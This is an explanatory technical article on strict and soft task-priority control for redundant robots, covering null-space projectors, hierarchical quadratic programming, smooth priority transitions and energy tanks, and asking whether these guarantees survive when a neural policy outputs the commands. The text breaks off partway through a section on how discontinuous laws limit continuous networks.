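# Whether the guarantees of prioritised robot control carry over to learned neural policies

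## What does a strict-priority robot controller guarantee?

Prioritised control is a family of methods for running several tasks of differing importance on one robot at once. For example, a humanoid reaching for a cup must also stay upright, keep its arm off the table and, if it can, keep the cup in view of its cameras. Staying upright matters more than reaching the cup, which matters more than keeping it in view. A prioritised controller takes such an ordered list and computes, many times a second, one motor command in which no task can interfere with a task above it. For analytic controllers, which compute the command from equations of the robot's geometry and mechanics, roboticists can prove this property in a few lines of linear algebra.

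Many newer robots instead get their commands from a learned policy, a neural network trained to map observations, such as joint angles and camera images, to robot commands. The structure of an ordinary network does not rank one task above another. Whether the analytic guarantees still hold for a learned policy depends on exactly what they are and what they rest on.

### Tasks, Jacobians and redundancy

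A task is a quantity the robot must control, such as the position of its hand or its distance to an obstacle, with a desired value or rate. Write q for the joint angles and σ for the task. The robot's geometry fixes σ as a function of q, and differentiating that function gives

σ̇ = J(q) q̇

where a dot marks a rate of change. The matrix J is the task Jacobian. It has one row for each dimension of the task and one column for each joint, and each entry is the speed at which one task coordinate changes when one joint turns at unit speed.

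A robot has redundancy when it has more joints than a task needs, so that many joint motions achieve the task equally well. Notomista, Selvaggio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Jacobian-based tasks* that redundancy depends on the task as well as the robot. Placing and orienting a hand in space takes six numbers, so an arm with seven joints has one more than it needs. If only the hand's position matters, which takes three numbers, the same arm has four more than it needs. Human arms are redundant too, which is why the elbow can still swing when the palm is flat on a table. The null space of a task is the set of joint velocities that leave the task unchanged, those with J q̇ = 0.

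When many joint velocities produce the desired task rate, the controller usually picks one using the pseudoinverse J⁺, which returns the smallest by sum of squares. If the rows of J are linearly independent, J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹, so JJ⁺ = I, the identity matrix. If they are not, JJ⁺ no longer equals I, but the weaker identity JJ⁺J = J holds in both cases.

### The two-task law

Yoshihiko Nakamura, Hideo Hanafusa and Tsuneo Yoshikawa set out the use of spare joints for lower-priority tasks in *Task-priority based redundancy control of robot manipulators* (1987). In present notation the law for two tasks is

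q̇ = J₁⁺v₁ + N₁u, with N₁ = I − J₁⁺J₁.

Here v₁ is the desired rate of task 1, the more important one, and u is any joint velocity that would serve task 2. The matrix N₁ is the null-space projector of task 1: it removes from u every component that would change task 1. The proof is one line:

J₁N₁ = J₁ − J₁J₁⁺J₁ = J₁ − J₁ = 0.

Multiplying the command by J₁ then gives J₁q̇ = J₁J₁⁺v₁ + J₁N₁u = v₁ + 0, so task 1 moves at exactly its desired rate if the rows of J₁ are independent. The u term is zero even when the rows are dependent.

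The proof places no condition on u, so u can be large, noisy or wrong without affecting task 1. The guarantee comes from how the controller computes the command and does not depend on the quality of the lower task.

For example, take an arm with two hinges that moves in a plane. Task 1 controls the direction in which the forearm points, which is the sum of the shoulder and elbow angles, so J₁ is the single row (1 1). Suppose the forearm should turn at v₁ = 1 radian per second, and the lower task supplies u = (1, 0), so the shoulder turns at 1 radian per second and the elbow stays still.

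The pseudoinverse of J₁ is the column (0.5, 0.5), so the first part of the command splits the turn equally between the joints. The projector N₁ has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and it changes u into (0.5, −0.5), a motion in which the elbow cancels the shoulder's turn. The full command is (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5) = (1, 0), and the forearm turns at 1 + 0 = 1, the desired rate. Without the projector, the sum would be (1.5, 0.5) and the forearm would turn at 2, twice the desired rate.

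A tenfold larger request, u = (10, 0), becomes (5, −5) after projection. The command is then (5.5, −4.5), and the forearm still turns at 1. A request of u = (1, 1) becomes (0, 0), because all of it would turn the forearm. So the lower task gets only the part of its request that doesn't affect the upper task, which may be nothing.

### More than two levels

An and Lee (2019), in *Prioritized Inverse Kinematics*, describe priority as a way of distributing a limited resource, the robot's degrees of freedom, among tasks. Each level uses some of them and passes the rest down. Bruno Siciliano and Jean-Jacques Slotine gave the general form for any number of levels in *A general framework for managing multiple tasks in highly redundant robotic systems* (1991). Their recursion starts from zero velocity, and at level k it adds a correction:

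q̇ₖ = q̇ₖ₋₁ + (JₖPₖ₋₁)⁺(vₖ − Jₖq̇ₖ₋₁).

The last bracket is the part of task k that the levels above have not already produced. The controller builds Pₖ₋₁, the projector for all the higher tasks together, by stacking their Jacobians into one matrix. The correction lies in the space that Pₖ₋₁ projects onto, so it changes none of the higher tasks.

It matters that the projector covers the higher tasks together. *An Overview of Null Space Projections for Redundant, Torque Controlled Robots* (Dietrich, Ott and Albu-Schäffer, 2015) compares two ways of building a hierarchy. The successive method passes the lowest command through the projector of each higher task in turn, while the augmented method uses a projector built from the stacked matrix.

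A three-joint example shows how successive projection differs from stacked projection. Let J₁ = (1 0 0) and J₂ = (1 1 0), and let a third task supply u = (1, 0, 0). The projector of task 2 turns u into (0.5, −0.5, 0), which does not affect task 2. The projector of task 1 then sets the first entry to zero, and the resulting motion, (0, −0.5, 0), changes task 2 at a rate of −0.5. The stacked projector leaves only the third joint free, so it turns u into zero and neither higher task is affected. Successive projection therefore always protects the top task, but it protects the middle ones only when the tasks happen not to overlap in this way.

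### Inequalities and hierarchical quadratic programming

Projectors suit tasks that can be written as equations, but many of the most important constraints on a robot are inequalities: a joint angle must stay below its stop, a motor below its top speed, a hand at least some distance from the robot's own chest. Dietrich, Wimböck and colleagues (2012), in *Integration of Reactive, Torque-Based Self-Collision Avoidance Into a Task Hierarchy*, describe the dilemma this creates for the classical methods. A permanently active constraint locks joints that other tasks could use, but if the controller activates the constraint only near the limit, the command jumps.

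In the two-hinge arm, a speed limit can break strict priority even when the projector is correct. Suppose neither joint can turn faster than 0.8. The motor driver clips the command (1, 0) to (0.8, 0), so the forearm turns at 0.8 instead of the required 1. The command (0.5, 0.5) was within the limit and would have met task 1 exactly. The lower task has in effect slowed the forearm by a fifth, although J₁N₁ is still zero.

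Hierarchical quadratic programming (HQP) removes this weakness by treating each level as an optimisation under constraints. Kanoun, Lamiraux and colleagues, in *Prioritizing linear equality and inequality systems*, gave a version in 2009 that accepts equations and inequalities at any level. At level k the solver minimises

½‖Aₖx − bₖ‖² + ½‖w‖², subject to Cₖx − w ≤ dₖ,

where x is the joint velocity. The equations Aₖx = bₖ and the inequalities Cₖx ≤ dₖ describe the tasks of that level. The vector w holds slack variables, which measure by how much the solution violates each inequality. The solver searches only among the values of x that were optimal for every level above.

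The guarantee depends on that last restriction, which works because all optimal solutions of one level have the same violations. Take two optimal solutions with violations w₁ and w₂. Neither can improve by moving towards the other, so w₁ᵀw₂ ≥ ‖w₁‖² and w₁ᵀw₂ ≥ ‖w₂‖². Adding the two inequalities gives ‖w₁ − w₂‖² ≤ 0, so w₁ = w₂. The solver can therefore fix a level's violations once it has solved that level. It keeps satisfied inequalities as they are and turns violated ones into equations at the values they reached. The set of allowed solutions can only shrink from one level to the next, so no lower level can worsen a higher one. Kanoun and colleagues note that the procedure reduces to the classical task-priority scheme when all the constraints are equations and the final preference is for the smallest velocity.

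In the two-hinge example, HQP would put the speed limits at the top, the forearm's rate below them and closeness to u at the bottom. The solution is (0.8, 0.2), which turns the forearm at exactly 1 and gives the lower task as much of its shoulder motion as the limit allows.

Kanoun and colleagues tried the method on motions for HRP-2, a Japanese humanoid. In one trial, the robot had to reach a ball under a table while looking at it. Balance and collision avoidance had the highest priority, followed by reaching and then looking. The robot reached and looked at the same time until its head came near the edge of the table. Its gaze then drifted off the ball, but its hand still got there. In another trial, the lowest-priority task was an inequality stating that the hand should stay outside a box-shaped region around the ball, so that it wouldn't block the cameras too early. The hand stayed behind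 one face of the box for as long as it could without preventing the reach, then entered the box and reached the ball.

Computing that second motion took about four times as long as the motion itself. Computation is no longer too slow, at least for problems of moderate size. *Recursive Hierarchical Projection for Whole-Body Control with Task Priority Transition* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports average computing times below 0.063 milliseconds for the 17 joints of a simulated humanoid's upper body.

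### Strict and soft priority

The discussion so far has covered strict priority, under which a lower-priority task may not worsen a higher-priority one by any amount. The common alternative is soft priority, in which the controller multiplies each task's error by a weight and minimises the sum. A lower-priority task may then worsen a higher-priority one if doing so reduces the weighted sum.

A one-variable example shows how weighting tasks differs from strict priority. Suppose the important task is x = 1, the lesser task is x = 0, and the weighted controller minimises w(x − 1)² + x². Setting the derivative to zero gives x = w/(w + 1), so the important task has an error of 1/(w + 1). A weight of 9 leaves an error of 0.1, and a weight of 999 leaves 0.001. Strict priority gives x = 1, which reduces the important task's error to zero, and no finite weight can do this.

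The error also depends on how hard the lesser task pulls. If its target is −99 instead of 0, the error becomes 100/(w + 1), and a weight of 99, which used to hold the error to 0.01, now lets it reach 1. A weight bounds the damage only if something else bounds the demands of the lower task. The projector needs no such bound. (When the tasks do not conflict, the difference disappears, since a weighted sum meets compatible tasks exactly at any positive weights.)

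In *On Weight-Prioritized Multi-Task Control of Humanoid Robots* (2018), Bouyarmane and Kheddar prove that for any chosen accuracy, some set of positive weights brings the weighted solution within that accuracy of the strict-priority solution. The proof assumes that the set of achievable errors, together with every combination of errors that is no better than an achievable one, is convex and contains its boundary. A humanoid's control problem meets both conditions when its constraints are linear, its variables are bounded and at least one feasible command exists.

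The same paper explains why the approximation does not become exact. Positive weights reach exactly those compromises at which no task can gain without limit per unit of loss elsewhere. The strict solution often does not meet this condition. In the example, moving from x = 1 to x = 1 − δ loses δ² on the important task and gains 2δ − δ² on the lesser one. The gain per unit of loss is 2/δ − 1, which grows without limit as δ shrinks. So for any finite weight on the important task, some small move away from x = 1 improves the weighted total.

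This is reassuring for people who use weights, but the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist for a given control problem. The problem changes at every step as the robot moves, so weights that suffice in one posture may be too weak in the next.

Bouyarmane and Kheddar also show that a small leftover error in a task's acceleration, even if it persists, causes only a bounded tracking error when the feedback on that task is suitably damped. If the squared acceleration error stays below ε, the tracking error settles within roughly √ε divided by the rate at which the feedback shrinks errors.

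Their case for soft priority rests on a distinction between constraints and tasks. The laws of motion, friction at the feet, torque limits, joint limits and collision avoidance are constraints, which the controller must satisfy outright. Reaching and looking are tasks, which need some flexibility when the robot is in an unstructured place. Even this "soft" controller therefore gives constraints strict priority over tasks. Bouyarmane and Kheddar report that many of the teams with an Atlas humanoid in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response competition, built their controllers on weighted optimisations of this kind. Notomista and colleagues choose soft priority because strict hierarchies easily produce a jump in the command when the order of tasks changes.

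Han and colleagues simulated an obstacle approaching the elbow of a humanoid whose tasks were, in order of priority, keeping its torso clear, holding the orientation of its hand, holding the position of its hand and keeping its arm clear. Under strict HQP, which solves the levels one after another, the hand strayed by at most 0.34 millimetres. Under generalised hierarchical control, which solves all tasks in a single optimisation and combines them through projectors, it strayed by up to 12.7 millimetres. Han and colleagues attribute the gap to the single optimisation, which cannot take the motion of the higher tasks into account when it solves the lower ones. The gap does not measure how much accuracy plain weighting would lose, because generalised hierarchical control is a different method.

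### What the guarantee assumes

The identity J₁N₁ = 0 holds on a real robot only under conditions that the proof leaves out, beginning with a correct model. The controller builds its projector N̂₁ from an estimate Ĵ₁ of the Jacobian. The true effect of the lower task on task 1 is then J₁N̂₁u, and since Ĵ₁N̂₁ = 0, this equals (J₁ − Ĵ₁)N̂₁u. This unwanted change in the higher task, called the priority error, is at most the size of the model error times the size of u. A good model makes the error small, but it is no longer zero for every u, and a larger u from the lower task magnifies it.

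Robots that take torque commands need more of the model. A torque acts on the hand through the masses of all the links, so a projector built from geometry alone can let a lower task accelerate the hand. Let M be the mass matrix, which relates joint accelerations to joint torques, and define J̄ = M⁻¹Jᵀ(JM⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹. The projector I − JᵀJ̄ᵀ then passes only torques that produce no task acceleration, because

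JM⁻¹(I − JᵀJ̄ᵀ) = JM⁻¹ − JM⁻¹ = 0.

Roboticists call this property dynamic consistency, and the 2015 overview by Dietrich and colleagues shows that infinitely many weighting matrices besides the mass matrix achieve it. Velocity-dependent forces also couple the priority levels. Dietrich, Ott and Albu-Schäffer (2013), in *Multi-Objective Compliance Control of Redundant Manipulators*, keep the priority order strict by actively cancelling these coupling terms, which again requires knowing them.

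The robot must also execute the command as given. When Notomista and colleagues model a robot by its joint velocities, they assume a fast low-level controller that reproduces whatever velocities it receives. In the two-hinge arm example with u = (10, 0), the command is (5.5, −4.5). If the elbow motor delivers only 90 per cent of its commanded speed, the joints move at (5.5, −4.05) and the forearm turns at 1.45 instead of 1. A 10 per cent shortfall in one motor causes a 45 per cent error in the top task because the projected motion depends on two large velocities cancelling.

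The remaining condition is enough actuator range, as the clipped command of the two-hinge arm showed. HQP can include the actuator limits as its top level, but this keeps commands within the motors' range only if the limits in the program match those of the motors. If task 1 cannot be achieved within the limits, HQP returns the smallest possible error, and the lower tasks still cannot add to it. Strict priority therefore guarantees that lower tasks do not interfere with higher ones, but not that the robot achieves any task. It also does not guarantee smooth commands, which can jump near a singularity, a posture in which J loses independent rows.

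### A guarantee for one instant

The controller solves a new problem at each step, using only the robot's current posture. Each solution respects the order of tasks, but the sequence of solutions can still fail to get the robot to its goal. *Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a mobile robot that must reach a goal behind a U-shaped obstacle, where avoiding the obstacle has priority over reaching the goal. The open side of the U faces the robot, so the straight line to the goal runs into the hollow.

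While the robot is far from any wall, collision avoidance leaves every direction free, and the lower task drives the robot straight towards the goal. At the bottom of the hollow, collision avoidance removes the forward component of the motion. No motion that would bring the robot closer to the goal remains, so it stops there permanently. The guarantee has held at every instant because the robot has not touched the obstacle. The robot could reach the goal by going around the outside, but it would first have to move away from the goal, and the lower task never drives it in that direction.

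The same shortsightedness affects robots that handle objects. Jauhri, Prasad and Chalvatzaki (2026) call HQP "purely myopic" in *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers*. A posture that is good for reaching a cupboard handle may be quite wrong for pulling the door open. Model predictive control, which optimises over a short stretch of the future instead of a single step, helps with some of this, but Jauhri and colleagues argue that it still cannot plan through a whole interaction without extensive tuning for each task.

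Dropping strict priority does not solve the problem either. When Kanoun and colleagues gave looking and reaching equal priority in the trial with the table, HRP-2 stopped halfway, with its head over the table and its hand short of the ball. To escape such traps, a controller needs some estimate of what an action leads to later. The projector has no such estimate, but reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, is designed to provide one. Rietz and colleagues propose combining task priority with reinforcement learning by letting the lower-priority task choose only among actions whose long-run results for the higher-priority task are close to the best possible.

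## What does a smooth change of priorities guarantee?

A robot's task priorities often have to change while it moves. A humanoid holding its hand on a target may have to abandon the target when an obstacle comes close, then return to it when the obstacle has gone. A priority transition is the interval in which the controller moves from one order of tasks to another. Roboticists want the command to stay continuous throughout, because a motor cannot follow a velocity that jumps. Strict priority conflicts with this continuity, even in a robot with one joint.

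### Why strict priority makes the command jump

Suppose task A requires a joint to turn at velocity 1 and task B requires velocity 0. Strict priority requires a command of 1 when A ranks higher and 0 when B does, so the command jumps by 1 when the tasks swap priorities. A better solver cannot prevent this, because any value in between, such as 0.5, gives the higher-priority task an error that it would not have without the other task. The controller therefore cannot both keep strict priority at every instant and keep the command continuous through the swap.

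The command can also jump when the order of tasks stays the same and only the posture changes. Take two joints and two tasks with Jacobians

J₁ = (1 0), J₂ = (cos θ, sin θ),

where the angle θ depends on the posture. Task 1 has the higher priority and a desired rate of 0, and task 2 has a desired rate of 1. Task 1 keeps the first joint still, so the second joint has to produce all of task 2, which requires a velocity of 1/sin θ. That is 2 at 30°, about 11.5 at 5° and about 57 at 1°. At θ = 0 the two Jacobians are identical and no permitted motion affects task 2. The pseudoinverse of a zero row is zero, so the command is 0. On the other side, at −1°, it is about −57.

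Task 1 keeps its desired rate of 0 in all of these postures, so the guarantee of strict priority holds even as the command becomes impossible to execute.

An and Lee prove that if a matrix varies continuously with posture, its pseudoinverse is continuous at a posture exactly when the matrix has the same rank (number of independent rows) at all nearby postures. Near a posture where the rank drops, the pseudoinverse grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the distance to the lower-rank matrix. In the example, the part of J₂ that task 1 leaves free is (0, sin θ). Its distance from the zero row is |sin θ|, which gives the factor 1/|sin θ|.

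### Damping and its cost

The usual remedy is damping, which replaces J⁺ with

J* = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹.

The damping constant λ penalises large joint velocities. In the example, the second joint's velocity becomes sin θ/(sin²θ + λ²), which is continuous and never exceeds 1/(2λ). The cost is accuracy, since task 2 now moves at only sin²θ/(sin²θ + λ²) of its desired rate. With λ = 0.1, the figures are:

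| θ | Joint velocity without damping | Joint velocity with damping | Rate achieved in task 2 with damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2.00 | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| 5° | 11.5 | 4.95 | 0.43 |
| 1° | 57.3 | 1.69 | 0.03 |
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even at 30°, where no damping is needed, task 2 falls 4 per cent short. To limit this loss, An and Lee consider damping that increases as the determinant of JJᵀ shrinks, so that it is light in ordinary postures and heavy only near a singularity.

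The effect of damping also depends on where the controller applies it. If the controller damps only the lower task's correction and keeps an exact projector, only the lower task loses accuracy. If the projector also uses the damped inverse J*, the lower task can disturb the upper one, because J(I − J*J) is no longer zero. For an upper-task Jacobian J with a single row of length 1 and λ = 0.1, about 1 per cent of the motion that the projector should remove gets through.

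Damping does not help with the swap of tasks A and B, which involves no singularity. It also fails at some singular postures. Suppose a single joint affects the upper task through the Jacobian J₁ = θ and the lower task through J₂ = 1, with desired rates of 0 and 1. When θ ≠ 0, the upper task requires the joint to stay still. When θ = 0, the joint has no effect on the upper task, so the lower task determines the command, which is 1. Damping with λ = 0.1 reduces the size of the jump only from 1 to 0.99.

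An and Lee show that no strict controller can be continuous in cases like this one. Their theorem covers controllers in which each task uses all the freedom left by the tasks above it, so that different demands produce different motions. Without that requirement, a robot that never moves would be a trivial counterexample, because its command is continuous and no task disturbs another.

### Whether a trajectory exists at all

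A controller's formula gives a joint velocity for each posture, and the robot's motion is the solution of the differential equation q̇ = u(t, q). The classical theorems guarantee that a solution exists if u is continuous and grows at most linearly with q. They guarantee that the solution is unique if u is also locally Lipschitz, meaning that the commands for nearby postures differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the postures. A strict-priority command may not meet the conditions for existence, so these theorems do not guarantee that the robot has any trajectory to follow.

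Mathematicians have weaker definitions of a solution for such cases. One is the Krasovskii solution, which exists under mild conditions and allows the velocity at a jump to be any average of the commands from the surrounding postures. But An and Lee point out that it need not respect priority. If the robot slides along the set of postures where the command jumps, its velocity is an average of several commands that each strictly obey the priority order, and this average may violate it.

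They therefore prove a replacement theorem that yields an ordinary solution. It assumes that the Jacobians are bounded and do not change with time except through the posture. It also requires one of two conditions near each posture where continuity fails. The simpler condition is that the demands of the tasks shrink at least in proportion to the distance d from that posture. The robot's speed there is then at most Md for some constant M, so d can shrink no faster than exponentially:

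d(t) ≥ d(0)e^(−Mt) > 0.

The robot may approach the bad posture but never reaches it, and the command is continuous everywhere along its path. To guarantee this, the designer has to make the tasks' demands fade in the right places. The theorem also assumes a fixed order of tasks, so it covers the motion between two swaps but not the swaps themselves.

### Blending one order into another

Transition methods temporarily give up strict priority to keep the command continuous. *Generalized Hierarchical Control* (Liu, Tan and Padois, 2015) replaces the yes-or-no order of two tasks with a number between 0 and 1. Each task gets its own projector, which removes a fraction of its motion in the directions that other tasks use. In the one-joint robot, task A commands 1 and task B commands 0. If a is the priority of B over A, the controller passes a fraction 1 − a of A's command and a fraction a of B's.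 The total is (1 − a) × 1 + a × 0 = 1 − a, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as a rises. When a = 0.5, the joint turns at 0.5, and both tasks have an error of 0.5.

In *Energy-Aware Hierarchical Control of Joint Velocities*, Wittmann, Hornung and colleagues (2023) ran this approach on two real seven-joint Franka arms, with a new command every millisecond. Each arm had four tasks: avoiding collisions, staying away from joint limits, reaching a goal and keeping a posture from which it could move easily. The controller computed the priorities from the robot's state. For example, the priority of collision avoidance rose linearly as the closest obstacle approached. The "energy" in the title is the arm's kinetic energy, which the controller trades against accuracy in the lower-priority tasks and which has no bearing on stability.

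For comparison, Wittmann and colleagues simulated the same motion with abrupt changes of priority. The velocity command jumped, and the priorities frequently switched back and forth. They had to simulate this version because the arms' control interface does not accept a discontinuous command.

Even in their smooth version, the combined command is continuous only if each task's own command is. For example, when the closest pair of points between an arm and its surroundings suddenly changes, the collision-avoidance command jumps, and the blending passes the jump on to the motors.

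### Recursive hierarchical projection

To avoid the loss of accuracy under generalised hierarchical control, Han and colleagues combine adjustable projectors with HQP. Their method starts from a priority matrix with one row per level and one column per task. The entry αᵢⱼ states how far task j has claimed its directions of motion by the end of level i. A value of 0 means that the levels below may ignore task j, and a value of 1 means that they must stay entirely in its null space. To compute the projector Pᵢ for the levels below level i, the controller takes six steps:

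1. It selects the tasks whose entry in row i differs from their entry in the row above.
2. It stacks the Jacobians of these tasks in descending order of αᵢⱼ.
3. It multiplies the stack by the previous projector Pᵢ₋₁ and discards rows that depend on earlier ones.
4. It applies a QR decomposition, which yields a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that the tasks use.
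5. It places the corresponding values of αᵢⱼ on the diagonal of a matrix Λ.
6. It computes Pᵢ = Pᵢ₋₁(I − QΛQᵀ).

If every entry of Λ is 1, the last bracket is the ordinary null-space projector. If an entry is 0.3, the projector removes 30 per cent of any motion in the corresponding direction. Sorting the tasks keeps the projector continuous when two priorities cross, because the tasks then have equal entries, so their order makes no difference.

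The controller also blends the targets. For a task with priority α at the current level, it replaces the target b with αb + (1 − α)Ax, where Ax is the value the higher levels already produce for that task. As α falls to 0, the target approaches Ax, and at 0 the task requires no change to the higher levels' solution.

When the order of priorities stays fixed, the method reduces to HQP. In the simulation of an obstacle approaching the elbow of UBTECH's Walker X humanoid, both methods gave identical commands and so the same 0.34-millimetre hand error.

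In a further simulation, the controller began to remove the hand-position task from the hierarchy when an obstacle came within 0.2 metres of the arm, and the robot bent over and folded its arms to get out of the way. The hand moved up to 0.17 metres from its target, compared with 0.21 metres under both generalised hierarchical control and an older HQP-based transition method. The hand-orientation task kept its priority throughout, and its error never exceeded 0.062 milliradians, compared with 1.45 milliradians under generalised hierarchical control. Smooth transitions had previously required much more computation in HQP. The older method took 56.6 per cent more computing time during the transition, while recursive hierarchical projection took 3.4 per cent more.

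Han and colleagues also interrupted one transition with another. An obstacle appeared while the controller was gradually freeing the robot's waist to help the hand reach a distant target. The controller then moved directly from that intermediate state towards a third priority order, and the joint velocities remained smooth.

These results come from simulation, and the paper does not prove that the command is continuous. A continuous projector does not guarantee a continuous command. At each level, the solver chooses a vector u and adds Pᵢ₋₁u to the motion. The published objective does not penalise u itself, so if the projector lets through only 1 per cent of a direction, the solver can make u a hundred times larger and recover the full motion. This becomes impossible only when α reaches exactly 1 and the projected Jacobian loses rank, which is when An and Lee's rule predicts a jump. A small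 penalty on u would remove the jump, but it is a form of damping and reduces accuracy in the same way.

### What stays protected during a transition

A task above the swap remains exactly protected. If the previous projector already satisfies J₁Pᵢ₋₁ = 0, then

J₁Pᵢ = J₁Pᵢ₋₁(I − QΛQᵀ) = 0

whatever the values in Λ. When two neighbouring tasks change places, the tasks below them also remain unable to disturb either one, because both have an entry of 1 by the time the controller reaches the lower levels. Only the two tasks that change places lose strict protection, and only from each other.

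A larger rearrangement exposes more tasks. If the lowest of five tasks moves to the top, it passes the other four, and each of them loses its strict protection from it. *Extended Set-based Tasks for Multi-task Execution and Prioritization* (2023) proves a matching result for soft priorities. Each task there has a slack δ, the amount by which the controller may relax it, and a smaller slack means a higher priority. During a transition of length T, the controller uses

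Δᵢ(t) = s(t)δ₁,ᵢ + (1 − s(t))δ₂,ᵢ, with s(t) = 1 − t/T,

where δ₁,ᵢ and δ₂,ᵢ are task i's slacks in the old and new orders. If task i has a smaller slack than task j in both orders, every such mixture preserves the inequality. The pair therefore keeps its order throughout, although a smaller slack is a weaker promise than zero disturbance.

Continuity is also easier to ensure with soft priorities. *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Task Execution and Prioritization* (2020) proves that, under mild assumptions, its controller is continuous while tasks are added, removed and reordered.

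How long the swapped tasks go without strict protection depends on what drives the transition. If a schedule of length T drives it, the transition ends at a known time. In the Walker X simulation, the distance to the obstacle set the priorities, which were intermediate at distances between 0.05 and 0.2 metres. An obstacle that stopped 0.12 metres away would therefore leave the controller between two priority orders indefinitely. Wittmann and colleagues likewise require a strict hierarchy from their controller only when priorities are not being rearranged.

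### Continuity does not imply stability

A smooth command can still make a robot unstable. Suppose a controller pulls a robot's hand toward a target like a spring, and the hand is 0.1 metres away. A spring of stiffness k stretched by x stores ½kx² of energy, so raising the stiffness from 100 to 200 newtons per metre raises the stored energy from 0.5 to 1 joule. If the hand stays still, a gradual increase adds the same half joule as a sudden one. A controller that stiffens the spring at the end of every swing and softens it at the centre adds energy each time, and the swings grow. Changing the order of tasks also changes the force the controller applies in a given posture, so it can add energy too.

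*Extended Set-based Tasks* comes closest to a stability proof for the transition itself. It uses the function V = ½‖z₂‖², where z₂ is a vector for the newly ordered stack of tasks, to show that the system is input-to-state stable during the switch. This means that a bounded disturbance can cause only a bounded deviation, and that the effect of the starting state dies away. Input-to-state stability rules out growing swings, but it does not guarantee that the swapped tasks stay accurate, because the bound on the deviation need not be small.

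Another approach is to limit the energy directly. A controller is passive if the energy it delivers never exceeds the energy it has received plus a fixed initial store. An energy tank enforces this in software by tracking the available energy. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) explains that all the energy the actuators put into the robot comes out of the tank, and that the controller must replace the desired action with a modified one when the tank runs out. A tank holding 1 joule can bring a 2-kilogram mass from rest to at most 1 metre per second, whatever the rest of the controller does.

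The tank does not depend on how the controller chose the action, so in principle it could also guarantee passivity during a priority transition. The same paper questions how much this proves, because the tank does not alter the action until it is empty. A tank with a generous initial store therefore makes the controller formally passive without changing its behaviour. *A Null-space based Approach for a Safe and Effective Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), which uses a tank to vary the apparent inertia of an arm, notes that the tank may also hold too little energy to carry out the desired behaviour passively. In effect, passivity takes priority over every task that draws energy from the tank.

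Designers can decide which tasks run short of energy first. According to *Interactive Force-Impedance Control* (2025), several tasks may share an energy tank according to their priority levels. The paper's own controller gives force control and impedance control (the spring-like behaviour) separate tanks. When the force-control tank runs low, the controller gradually switches force control off, and impedance control can continue.

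A running controller can also fall short of what was proved about it. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) tested an energy tank with a maximum of 1 joule while varying an arm's stiffness. The tank exceeded the passive limit by 0.036 joules at start-up and by 1.17 joules in an impact experiment. These figures are for changes of stiffness, and the violation could be much larger or smaller when the order of tasks changes.

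## What is lost when a neural policy has no projection?

In a prioritised controller, a neural network can supply only u, the joint velocity that would serve the lower-priority task, and leave the rest to the analytic law, or it can replace the law and output the whole joint command. The proof of strict priority still holds only if the network's output passes through the projector.

### Guarantee by construction and guarantee by training

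When the network supplies u, the projector N₁ keeps its output from interfering with task 1. Roboticists can call this a guarantee by construction because it follows from how the controller computes the command, and so holds for every setting of the network's parameters, trained or untrained. Training may improve or worsen performance on the lower task, but it can't break the protection of task 1. The conditions on the model, the motors and the actuator limits still apply.

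Now let the network output the whole command. Write q̇* for the command that the analytic law would give and e for the network's error, so that q̇ = q̇* + e. Then

J₁q̇ = J₁q̇* + J₁e = v₁ + J₁e,

and the priority error is J₁e. In the two-hinge arm, J₁ = (1 1) and the correct command was (1, 0). An error of e = (0.02, 0.01) makes the command (1.02, 0.01), so the forearm turns at 1.03 instead of 1. If the same error had occurred in u, the projector would have reduced it to (0.005, −0.005), and the forearm would still have turned at 1.

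An error does not affect task 1 if it lies in that task's null space. For example, an error of (0.02, −0.02) leaves the forearm's rate unchanged, even though it is larger than an error of (0.02, 0.01). Without a projector, nothing in the network's structure keeps its errors in the null space.

Even if a network starts with an exact projector, it can lose the guarantee if training can alter that projector. Suppose a designer builds N₁ into the network as an ordinary layer, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and one training update moves the first weight to 0.51. J₁ times this layer is now (0.01, 0) instead of (0, 0), so a request of u = (10, 0) changes the forearm's rate by 0.1, and u = (100, 0) changes it by 1. For most tasks N₁ also varies with posture, so the network would have to reproduce a different matrix at every posture.

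### Why a low training loss is not a bound

Training by imitation minimises a loss, typically the average of the squared error ‖e‖² over a set of training states. Strict priority must hold in every state, but the average can be small even when the error in one state is large.

Suppose two networks are trained on the same 1,000 states of the two-hinge arm. The first has an error of (0.032, 0.032) in every state, while the second is exact in 999 states and has an error of (1, 1) in the last. Both have a loss of about 0.002. The desired turning rate for the forearm is 1, and the first network turns it at 1.064 in every state, but the second turns it at 3 in the state where it has an error.

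The loss limits how common large errors are. With a loss of 0.002, ‖e‖ can exceed 0.1 in at most 20 per cent of the training states, since a larger share would push the average of ‖e‖² above 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002. But this bound doesn't identify those states, and it doesn't apply outside the training set. A robot under the network's control will reach states outside the set, because its errors carry it away from the motions in the data.

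A designer can also penalise the priority error more heavily, for example by minimising the average of w(J₁e)² + ‖N₁e‖² with a large weight w. This applies soft priority during training instead of in the controller. It usually reduces the typical priority error, but individual errors can still be large because the loss is an average.

### What continuity costs

Some strict-priority laws are discontinuous, so an ordinary network can't imitate them closely in every state, however long it trains. A strict law's output jumps where two tasks swap priorities and, as An and Lee showed, can also jump at postures where a projected Jacobian changes rank. Networks built from matrix multiplications and the usual activation functions, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), are continuous. Their output can jump only if the designer adds a selection step, such as picking the highest-scoring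 option.

Suppose the law's command approaches c₋ on one side of the jump and c₊ on the other, where c₋ and c₊ are a distance Δ apart. The network has a single output f at the jump. The distances from f to c₋ and c₊ add up to at least Δ, so at least one of them is Δ/2 or more. The network's error therefore reaches Δ/2, or comes arbitrarily close to it, at states near the jump.

If the network's slope is bounded, the error also extends over a minimum width. Let the command depend on one variable and jump from 0 to Δ, and let the network's output change by at most L per unit of that variable. To keep its error within δ, the network must output at most δ on the low side and at least Δ − δ on the high side. Climbing from one value to the other takes a distance of at least

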